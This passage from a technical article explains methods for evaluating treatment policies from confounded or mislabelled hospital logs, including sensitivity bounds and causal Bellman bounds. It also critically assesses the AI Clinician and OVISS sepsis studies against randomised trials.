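If the ward had no scanner, the log would show the orders but not who received the drug. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) studies logs like this, in which the true action is hidden and the recorded one is sometimes wrong. Staff may enter a treatment late, miscode it, or order one that nobody gives. If half the patients receive a treatment and 20% of the records are wrong in each direction, comparing the recorded groups shows only 60% of the treatment's effect.

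Their method, LURE, treats the recorded action, the reward and the next state as three clues to the true action. Suppose the record indicates that a patient got no drug, and such records are right 80% of the time, so the odds that the patient got it are 1 to 4. If the patient's blood pressure then changes in a way that is eight times as likely with the drug, the odds become 2 to 1. LURE starts with a guess at these probabilities for every step in the log, uses them as weights to fit models of the recorded action, the reward and the next state, and updates the probabilities with those models. It repeats this until the probabilities settle.

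Bian and colleagues prove that the true value is recoverable if the three clues are independent given the state and the true action, each clue depends on the action, and the record is more accurate than a random guess. Without the last condition, LURE could separate the steps into two groups but couldn't identify which group got the drug.

In simulations with 50 histories of 50 steps each, between 5% and 30% of the recorded actions were wrong. LURE's estimates stayed close to the true value, and its 95% confidence intervals contained that value in 91% to 98% of runs. Five standard methods that treated the recorded actions as correct were biased. One of the tasks was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Bian and colleagues modified it so that one of the two actions also shifted the next state and raised the reward, which makes the hidden action easier to infer than in standard CartPole.

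They also applied LURE to 500 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis. The log covers 20 decisions per stay. The outcome is a long-run total of organ-failure scores with no fixed end, in which each score counts 10% less than the one before, so lower is better:

| Policy for intravenous fluids | Standard estimate (95% interval) | LURE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
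| Never give | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |
| Give when the score is 3 or more | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.6) | 65.9 (64.3 to 67.5) |

The standard method can't distinguish between the three policies, while LURE gives a clearly higher estimate for always giving fluids. But nobody knows the true values, and the clues may not be independent, because the organ-failure score and the next state both reflect how the patient is doing. LURE also assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the true treatment and the outcome. It corrects only errors in the recorded action, so a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient would bias it as much as it would bias any other method.

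### Combining records from two populations

A log may also come from the wrong population. Liao and colleagues give the example of controlling a strain of influenza in a region with no suitable data on that strain. The available records cover related strains in that region and the same strain in other regions.

Suppose the records from one region show that a drug cures 90% of patients with healthy lungs and 60% of those with lung disease. In that region, 10% of patients have lung disease, so the drug cures 87% overall. The older records show that 40% of patients in the target region have lung disease. Weighting the first region's cure rates by the target region's mix of patients gives an expected cure rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% in the target region.

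The cure rates must themselves be free of confounding, so Liao and colleagues estimate them with instruments. Doctors' hidden knowledge may also be related to who has lung disease, which then needs an instrument of its own. They tested the combination in small simulations, against versions with a part missing. The first column of results is the typical error in the estimated effects of single decisions, and the second is the reward lost over five decisions. The figures are for the largest samples or the level at which a method stopped improving:

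| Method | Error, one decision | Reward lost, five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Without instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| First population only | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Both populations pooled, no correction | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Only the full method kept improving with more data, but it needed a lot. With 1,000 histories from each population, it lost 0.119, which was worse than two of the incomplete methods did once their results had levelled off. The simulations satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so they don't show what happens when an instrument is invalid or when the cure rates differ between regions.

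### What each method needs

Anyone working with a real log has to choose a method based on which assumptions are believable, because they can use the log to detect a weak proxy or instrument but usually not an invalid one.

| Method | What the log must contain | What it recovers | What the log can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proxies | Two informative readings of the confounder | The value of each action | The readings' errors are independent; one reading has no separate link to the outcome, the other none to the action |
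| Past and future observations | Observations at every step and one from before the first decision | The value of a policy over several steps | The observations are separate noisy readings of one hidden state, and that state contains everything relevant about the past |
| Instrument | Something that shifts the action, at every step if there are several | The effect of the action, or its effect on those whose action the instrument changed | The instrument is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the action |
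| Mediator | The step between action and outcome, with every value occurring under every action | The value of each action | The action has no other effect, and the confounder doesn't influence the mediator directly |
| LURE | A noisy record of the action, the reward and the next state | The value of a policy over the true actions | The three clues are independent given the state and the true action, and there is no hidden confounder |
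| Two populations | One source for the effects and another for the mixture of patients, plus instruments | The value in a third population | The effects and the mixture carry over unchanged, and the instruments are valid |

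## Bounding the value when it cannot be recovered

Often nobody recorded a proxy, an instrument or a mediator. We then can't tell from the ward's log whether the treatment helps, but we can still calculate how wrong the estimates might be, given a limit on how strongly the doctors' hidden knowledge influenced their decisions. Researchers usually set that limit with the marginal sensitivity model, which *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) attributes to Tan (2006). The model assumes that the hidden variable multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by at most Γ.

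Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn this into limits on the importance weights. The ward's doctors treated half of all patients, so the overall odds of treatment were 1 to 1, and each patient's true odds lie between 1/Γ and Γ. The right weight for a treated patient is 1 divided by the probability of treatment, which equals 1 + 1/odds. Every weight is therefore between

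1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ

The weights must also average 2, because the 1,000 treated patients stand in for all 2,000. The same limits apply to the untreated patients.

On this scale, the ward's true Γ is 9, so the weights are between 1.11 and 10. The lowest survival rate that fits the log comes from giving the large weights to treated patients who died. Only 100 of them can have a weight of 10, because the weights must total 2,000 and 100 × 10 + 900 × 1.11 already reaches that. The 635 survivors all have the smallest weight, so the lower bound is 635 × 1.11 / 2,000 = 0.353. For the upper bound, 100 survivors get a weight of 10 and the other 535 get 1.11, which gives 0.797.

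| Limit on the hidden variable | Survival if everybody is treated | Survival if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (no confounding) | 0.635 | 0.850 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.476 to 0.726 | 0.775 to 0.888 |
| Γ = 9 (the true strength) | 0.353 to 0.797 | 0.472 to 0.917 |
| None | 0.318 to 0.818 | 0.425 to 0.925 |
| True values | 0.775 | 0.650 |

At Γ = 9 the two ranges overlap, so an analyst can't tell from the log which policy is better. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would get separate ranges and wrongly conclude that treating nobody is better. The true value of treating everybody would lie outside its range. The ranges first touch at Γ = 0.365/0.15 ≈ 2.43, the ratio of the two death rates in the log. The analyst could truthfully report that the ranges favor treating nobody for any Γ below 2.43, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the true Γ is 9.

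More patients wouldn't narrow these ranges, though more recorded variables might. If the log includes age, for example, the weights have to average out within each age group as well as overall. According to *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), earlier methods based on linear programming give wider bounds than necessary, and Dorn and Guo worked out the tightest ones in 2022.

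### Choosing Γ

Since Γ describes something nobody recorded, one can't estimate it from the log. A common approach is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. Kallus and Zhou demonstrate this with the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in an observational study and a randomised trial at the same time. In the observational study, women who took the hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. The trial stopped its hormone treatment early because heart disease became more common.

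Kallus and Zhou dropped each recorded variable in turn from their model of who took the hormones and measured how much the odds changed. For all but highly predictive variables such as age, the odds ratios stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2. So if no hidden variable predicts hormone use as strongly as age does, a Γ of about 1.2 may be enough.

The reliability of this comparison depends on which variables were recorded. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives a favourable example from treatments to prevent lung cancer, where a hidden variable is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes, which doctors record. On the ward, the most important variable is missing from the record, so a comparison with recorded variables would probably make Γ far too small.

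To choose Γ, Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions. They also suggest finding the Γ at which a conclusion fails and then judging whether confounding that strong is plausible. Statisticians call this Γ the design sensitivity, and on the ward it is 2.43. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) still calls the choice of Γ "an important yet unresolved issue".

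### Changing a policy only when the worst case is an improvement

A decision-maker can use the bounds to decide when to keep the current policy. Kallus and Zhou start from a baseline, such as the current standard of care, and look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over it. If no policy is sure to improve on the baseline, they keep the baseline. They prove that, if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows.

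With Γ = 9, the method never recommends a change on the ward, because switching from treating everybody to treating nobody could lower survival by as much as 0.797 − 0.472 = 0.325, and the opposite switch could lower it by as much as 0.564. With Γ = 2, the method would recommend switching from treating everybody to treating nobody. The calculated gain in survival would be at least 0.775 − 0.726 = 0.049, but survival would actually fall by 0.125.

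Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the hormone data. They learned policies from the records of 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial, which assigned hormones at random. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an artificial bonus for each treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. They compared the policies with a baseline of treating nobody.

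With a small bonus, ordinary methods did harm and the robust method stayed at or near the baseline. With a moderate bonus, ordinary methods still did harm, but for some values of Γ the robust method found women who would benefit. With a large bonus, nearly everyone should have been treated, and the robust method did worse than the ordinary one because it treated too few.

They also checked how each policy would perform if the confounding were stronger than the Γ used to train it. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value were between 1.1 and 1.2. Training with Γ = 1.14 protected against values up to 1.2, and the policy performed only slightly worse if the confounding was weaker. Small changes in Γ can therefore matter a lot, although the outcome here was partly artificial.

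### Why the bounds widen with more decisions

Importance weighting multiplies one weight per decision, so the uncertainty in the weights multiplies too. Suppose the doctors treat half the patients at every decision, and half of those who were treated every time survived. How many would survive if everybody were treated every time? Each decision can reduce the survivors' weight to (1 + 1/Γ)/2 of its usual value, so after T decisions the lower bound is

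0.5 × ((1 + 1/Γ)/2)ᵀ

and the upper bound is 1 minus this number.

| Γ | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.458 to 0.542 | 0.324 to 0.676 | 0.209 to 0.791 | 0.088 to 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.028 to 0.972 | 0.002 to 0.998 |

Useful bounds on a long task need a further assumption. Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden variable affects only one known decision, so the bounds widen only once. They also require the weights to average to one. A cruder bound ignores this requirement, dividing every good outcome by Γ and multiplying every bad one by Γ, even though the weights can't all take their worst values at once.

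They tested both bounds in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, where doctors' hidden knowledge affected only whether they gave antibiotics on arrival. Giving antibiotics was in fact better. When the true Γ was 5, their bounds confirmed this for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the crude bounds stopped confirming it at 1.75. (On the scale used for the ward, their value of 5 is only about 2.2.)

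A second test simulated speech therapy for autistic children who speak very little. One policy starts with a therapist and adds a speech device after 12 weeks if the child is responding slowly, and the other uses the device throughout. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influenced which children got the device at week 12. In a version where the first policy was worse, the ordinary estimate ranked it higher, but the bounds showed that confounding might explain its lead. In another version the first policy was better, and the bounds confirmed this for any Γ up to 4.2.

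The method has trouble beyond about ten decisions, because few recorded patients will have followed the new policy throughout. Namkoong and colleagues also say that allowing even two to five confounded decisions would need a different approach.

Another option is to assume that the hidden variable may affect every decision but is independent of the past given the current recorded state. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this assumption to bound the long-run average reward of a task that never ends. They warn that without it, one might have to be "infinitely conservative". They tested the method only on very small problems, such as a 3 × 3 grid with a hidden wind.

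Bruns-Smith and Zhou use the assumption in robust fitted Q-iteration, which can handle continuous states. Where ordinary fitted Q-evaluation averages the reward and the next state's value, the robust version uses the worst average that Γ allows. If the doctors take an action with probability π_b, the weight limits give

worst average = α × ordinary average + (1 − α) × average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of cases

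where α = π_b + (1 − π_b)/Γ. For the ward's treated patients at Γ = 9, α is 0.556 and the worst tenth of patients all died, so the result is 0.556 × 0.635 = 0.353, as before.

The hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step, so the errors add up instead of multiplying. In the example with Γ = 2, if each step earns a reward of 0 or 1 and the hidden variable affects only that reward, the average reward per step stays between 0.375 and 0.625 however long the task is. The range of the total reward widens faster if the hidden variable also affects the next state.

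Researchers can partly test this assumption. If a hidden variable persists, earlier states will usually help to predict what happens next, even when the current state is known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou provide a test for this and suggest adding a few earlier states to the current one if the assumption fails the test. They advise against using their method if the main concern is a lasting confounder, such as a patient's medical history or social circumstances. The 2020 paper had listed socio-economic status among the confounders its assumption allowed, so the later advice is more cautious.

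### Bounds that need no Γ

If nobody can defend a value of Γ, the range of possible rewards still gives bounds. Half the ward's patients were treated, and 63.5% of those treated survived. If the doctors had treated the other half too, anywhere from none to all of those patients might have survived. Survival under "treat everybody" is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.635 = 0.318 and at most 0.818, as in the table's row with no limit. But with two actions, these ranges always overlap, so they can never prove that one action is better.

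Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to a series of decisions with the causal Bellman equation. They assume that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at every step. A lower bound on the value of action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × E[r + γV(s′) | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) × (r_min + γ min V)

Here V(s′) is the highest Q available in the next state, γ discounts later rewards, r_min is the lowest possible reward and min V is the value of the worst state. The first part uses the cases where the demonstrator took action a. The second assumes action a would have had the worst possible outcome whenever the demonstrator chose differently.

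Causal DQN, the deep-learning version, updates its estimates for every action after each recorded step. It applies the usual update to the action the demonstrator took and the worst-case update to all the others. The worst-case update uses the lowest value among some randomly sampled states.

In the tests on Atari games, Li and colleagues first found out which parts of the screen influenced the demonstrator, then hid some of them from the learner. These are the average scores in four of the 12 games:

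| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | Standard network, same data | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent and score | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Much of the ring, score and time | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | Tunnels and score | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| ChopperCommand | Radar, score and lives | 1,280 | 1,076 | 1,658 |

Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the 12 games. In Gopher, the demonstrator tracked the gopher as it moved underground, while Causal DQN waited near the centre and moved when a gopher started digging its way out. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on spurious cues, which the mask removed. The tests were favourable to Causal DQN because the mask often hid parts of the screen that a good player doesn't need.

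Ranking actions by their lower bounds is also unfair, because it favours the actions the demonstrator usually takes. On the ward, the lower bound on survival is 0.425 for not treating and 0.318 for treating, so a learner that maximised it would treat nobody. At least 42.5% of patients would survive, but treating everybody would save more. Because of this bias, some of Causal DQN's success may come from imitation. Li and colleagues' main results don't include a behavioural clone, which would have been a useful comparison.

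### Using an upper bound to guide practice

Loose bounds are less of a problem if the learner can practise afterwards. Juliani and colleagues reverse the causal Bellman equation, replacing the lowest reward and the worst state with the highest reward and the best state. This gives an upper bound φ(s) on how much the learner could earn from each state. During practice, the learner receives the shaped reward

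r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

so it gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel out, apart from those at the beginning and end, so the best policy stays the same. A poor bound can slow down learning, but it doesn't change what there is to learn.

Robot control needs several approximations. For instance, every exact action has probability zero when actions are continuous, so the method uses probability densities instead. It also searches for the best next state only among states near the current one. The result is therefore no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

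The average score of 1.29 times the baseline in the 18 tasks with missing sensor readings overstates the typical gain. The median was 1.09, and more than half of the average gain came from one version of Hopper, where the score rose from 372 to 1,442. When the angle of Hopper's thigh joint was missing, shaping raised the score from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,300 for a robot with all its sensors. Shaping made no difference when all four position readings were missing (304 against 305).

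Shaping scored higher than no shaping in 15 of the 18 tasks, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest loss was with the four-legged Ant robot, from 3,750 to 2,963. Within Hopper, the gains tended to be larger when the missing reading carried more information about later rewards. Shaping based on recordings of mediocre or poor performance still helped, though less than shaping based on expert recordings.

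### Comparing models that fit the log equally well

The delphic method of Pace and colleagues is less cautious, because it considers a limited set of explanations for the log instead of every possible one. Take the two explanations that fit the ward's log perfectly, the true one and the one in which the doctors toss a coin:

| Policy | Severity matters | Coin toss | Average | Standard deviation |
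|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 0.775 | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.07 |
| Treat nobody | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.10 |

The standard deviation measures the delphic uncertainty, and the learner subtracts a multiple of it from the average. With a penalty of one standard deviation, treating nobody still has the higher value (0.65 against 0.635), but with a penalty of two, treating everybody does (0.565 against 0.55). Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, much as they have to choose Γ.

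The result also depends on which models are in the set. If all of them gave the doctors' hidden knowledge little influence, their values would be nearly the same, and the penalty would be too small to matter. Bounds based on Γ cover every model within the stated limit, so they give a guarantee that a handful of trained models can't.

In the test on intensive-care records, this cautious penalty lowered the score only slightly when no variables were missing. Worst-case bounds can reduce performance much more. In the hormone study, the robust method lost some of the benefit when the therapy was good for nearly everyone. On the ward, bounds with the correct Γ would keep a bad policy in place indefinitely.

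## Judging a treatment policy learned from hospital records

We can check estimates for the invented ward against its true survival rates, but nobody knows the true rates behind real hospital records, so readers have to judge a policy learned from them by indirect evidence. The best-known case is sepsis. Besides antibiotics, doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, so the records contain many different treatments to compare. But sicker patients tend to get larger doses, for reasons that are only partly in the record.

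### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on records from one teaching hospital, with 17,083 intensive-care admissions in all. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The method has four steps:

1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour periods and sort the periods into 750 states, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
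2. Divide the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. Count how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action.
4. Calculate the policy with the highest value, where survival counts as 100 and death as −100.

On the test hospitals, importance weighting gave this policy a value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy used less fluid than the doctors did and gave vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with 17%. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's and rose as doses moved further above or below them.

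If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 means about 8% of patients would die. The actual hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the estimate implies that changing the doses of two ordinary treatments would halve deaths.

### Few matching patients, and odd policies that score well

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had already examined this kind of estimate in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Three of them, including Komorowski and Celi, also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper. They used the same hospital database, 25 actions and, for most tests, 750 states, so their results apply to the method more than to the exact policy.

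If a policy recommends exactly one action at each step, importance weighting can use only the patients whose doctors made the same choice at every step. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, that left only 25 on average. With a mortality rate of about 21%, an estimate from 25 patients has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The AI Clinician's test set was 20 times as large, so it may have included several hundred usable patients.

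But those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 periods compared with 13 for all patients. If doctors agree with a policy half the time, one patient in eight will match it for three periods, but only one in about 8,000 will match it for 13. The estimate is therefore of very little use for judging the policy on long illnesses.

With one common form of importance weighting, the policy with the highest estimated value was never to treat anyone. Only patients who received neither treatment count towards that policy's value, and doctors leave patients untreated when they aren't very ill. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out a similar result in the AI Clinician paper. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model, and in most of them giving no drugs had a higher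 estimated value than the doctors' treatment.

In their 2019 reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agree that the no-drug estimate includes only the healthiest patients. They argue that this bias can't explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. They add that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The higher vasopressor use does show that the policy isn't simply "do nothing". But its score still comes from the patients whose treatment happened to match it, and a 5% match rate in each state leaves very few patients whose treatment matches throughout.

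The finding that mortality was lowest where actual and recommended doses matched is even weaker evidence for the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy, a random policy and one that never treats. All three curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses are close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the gap mostly measures how much the patient received, and the patients who received the most were the sickest.

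Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the blood pressure was dangerously low. Komorowski and colleagues object that Jeter's group used a different model and a small part of the data, and hand-picked the patient. They are right that this example doesn't show the same flaw in the AI Clinician, which could choose only actions that doctors took fairly often. But Gottesman and colleagues also saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients in the record had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, even though doctors had hardly ever tried it.

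Both sides agree that the policy needed prospective testing on new patients. Komorowski and colleagues call it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

### OVISS

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin to a patient's treatment. Patients in septic shock, in which sepsis causes persistently low blood pressure, usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The rule determines every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

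| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decision matched the rule than when it didn't (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

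The jump from 31% to 87% deserves some suspicion because the OVISS rule can recommend only one treatment. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that decided only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it chose the tube much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more treatment, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

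### What randomised trials have tested

No randomised trial of the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule appears to have been published by late 2026. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in hospitals. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how AI advice changes critical care physicians' choices. Experts rated those choices, but their ratings can't show whether patients would live longer.

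Trials have tested simpler versions of the same ideas. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes one at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until they reached 0.4, with the first policy chosen at random.

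In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported that a study by Intermountain Health, the trial's sponsor, had found no improvement in survival from giving a septic shock drug earlier. This appears to be the same trial. The result counts against the idea that earlier vasopressin saves lives, but it doesn't refute OVISS, whose rule chooses a different moment for each patient. The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, but an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality only from 33.0% to about 28.5%.

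Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal describe another trial relevant to the AI Clinician's general advice, a large study of early septic shock in emergency departments. The trial compared restricted fluids and early vasopressors with more fluids and later vasopressors, and found no difference in deaths within 90 days. It didn't test adjusting doses to each patient, as the AI Clinician does. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a similar shift in treatment would halve mortality.

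New observational studies are still prone to confounding. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. But doctors also followed the protocol when they withheld vasopressin from patients whose shock was too mild for the dose to reach 0.25, and these patients were already less likely to die. The difference remained after adjustment for recorded severity, though de Nadal warns that confounding may explain it.

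### Faults that aren't confounding

Some faults, such as a badly chosen reward, would remain even if the record contained everything the doctors knew. In OVISS, each hour of survival added 1 point, death subtracted 20, and improvements in measurements such as blood pressure added a few more. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive-care research, points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward equal weight, the result was no longer statistically significant.

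Jeter and colleagues have the opposite complaint about the AI Clinician, whose reward depends only on survival and not on restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that treatments that improve such measurements have sometimes worsened survival in trials. Rewarding only survival seems safer, although a reward that comes only at the end makes learning harder.

Coarse time steps are another fault. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour step. The average for that step may look normal, so the policy may learn to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. This does create confounding, because the learner's data omit the doctor's reason. But the original record still contains it, and shorter steps can restore it. OVISS used one-hour steps, and its result lost statistical significance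 with two-hour steps.

Sorting patients into states can also make a policy arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same data into 100 states several times, starting from different random points. The resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. The record of the treatment itself may also be wrong, a problem Bian and colleagues tried to correct.

### Five checks, in order

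1. List what the clinicians knew that the record lacks. The OVISS data don't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add antibiotics and the results of bacterial cultures, and The Bottom Line adds ultrasound scans of the heart. Such a list shows where confounding could come from, but not how much there is. A short list isn't proof of safety either, since doctors may not be aware of everything that influences them.

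2. Find the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients who support the estimate. If patients have different weights w, the usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw². With 24 patients of weight 1 and one of weight 10, it gives 34² / 124 ≈ 9, not 25. OVISS gives some related figures. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% started in the recommended hour. In the 628 Californian test patients, the rule's estimated advantage in reward was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. This check can expose an estimate based on a handful of people. It can't rule out confounding, because half of the invented ward's 2,000 patients matched "treat everybody" and the estimate was still wrong.

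3. See whether the method reproduces a known trial result. Ideally, the researchers use the same records and method to answer a question that a trial has already settled. The hormone studies, in which the trial contradicted the observational data, show why. Kalimouttou and colleagues don't report such a test, but one can compare their result with trials of vasopressin. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) and consider the OVISS benefit larger than expected. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9 when death is this common. It is harder to explain why the odds of needing a kidney machine were 0.47 times as high when doctors matched the rule, since The Bottom Line says that earlier trials found little improvement in kidney function. A method that fails this check is in trouble. One that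 passes may still be wrong about a different decision, with different hidden reasons behind it.

Subgroups of a trial are weaker evidence because they can differ by chance. In the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial, 35.4% of patients given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 39.3% of those given only norepinephrine, according to *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock*, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among less severe cases, the figures were 26.5% and 35.7%, as *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports. This subgroup result fits the OVISS rule's preference for starting early.

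4. Look for effects on outcomes that the treatment can't affect. Researchers call these negative-control outcomes. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether matching the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered hour as opposed to an even-numbered one, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This can reveal an error in the analysis, but it can hardly detect confounding, because being sicker doesn't make anyone more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour. A better control would share the hidden causes of death without responding to the treatment, such as the number of hospital stays in the year before. If patients whose doctors matched the rule had fewer earlier stays even after adjustment, they were probably healthier to begin with. Finding no difference would rule out only the hidden causes that the control shares.

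OVISS also included a negative-control exposure, a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. Matching this rule wasn't associated with lower mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is some evidence against the idea that early vasopressin is merely a sign of attentive doctors, whose patients would presumably have lower mortality under either rule. But the fixed rule isn't a clean control, because early vasopressin could itself help or harm.

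5. Work out how much hidden confounding would reverse the conclusion. One can find the Γ at which the bounds for two policies begin to overlap, or use the E-value, as OVISS does. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden variable would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

    E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When death is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. For OVISS that is √0.81 = 0.90. Putting its reciprocal, 1.11, into the E-value formula gives the published value of 1.46. The same calculation for 0.91, the confidence limit closest to no effect, gives only about 1.27. So a hidden variable that made doctors 1.27 times as likely to match the rule, and death 1.27 times less likely, could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt antibiotics might do this if the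 teams that give them also start vasopressin early. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe a confounder that raises both adherence and mortality, but that kind would hide a benefit rather than create a false one.

An E-value doesn't show whether such a variable exists. The formula also assumes a single treatment decision, but the doctors in OVISS could reconsider every hour. A slight hidden preference can have a large effect over many decisions.
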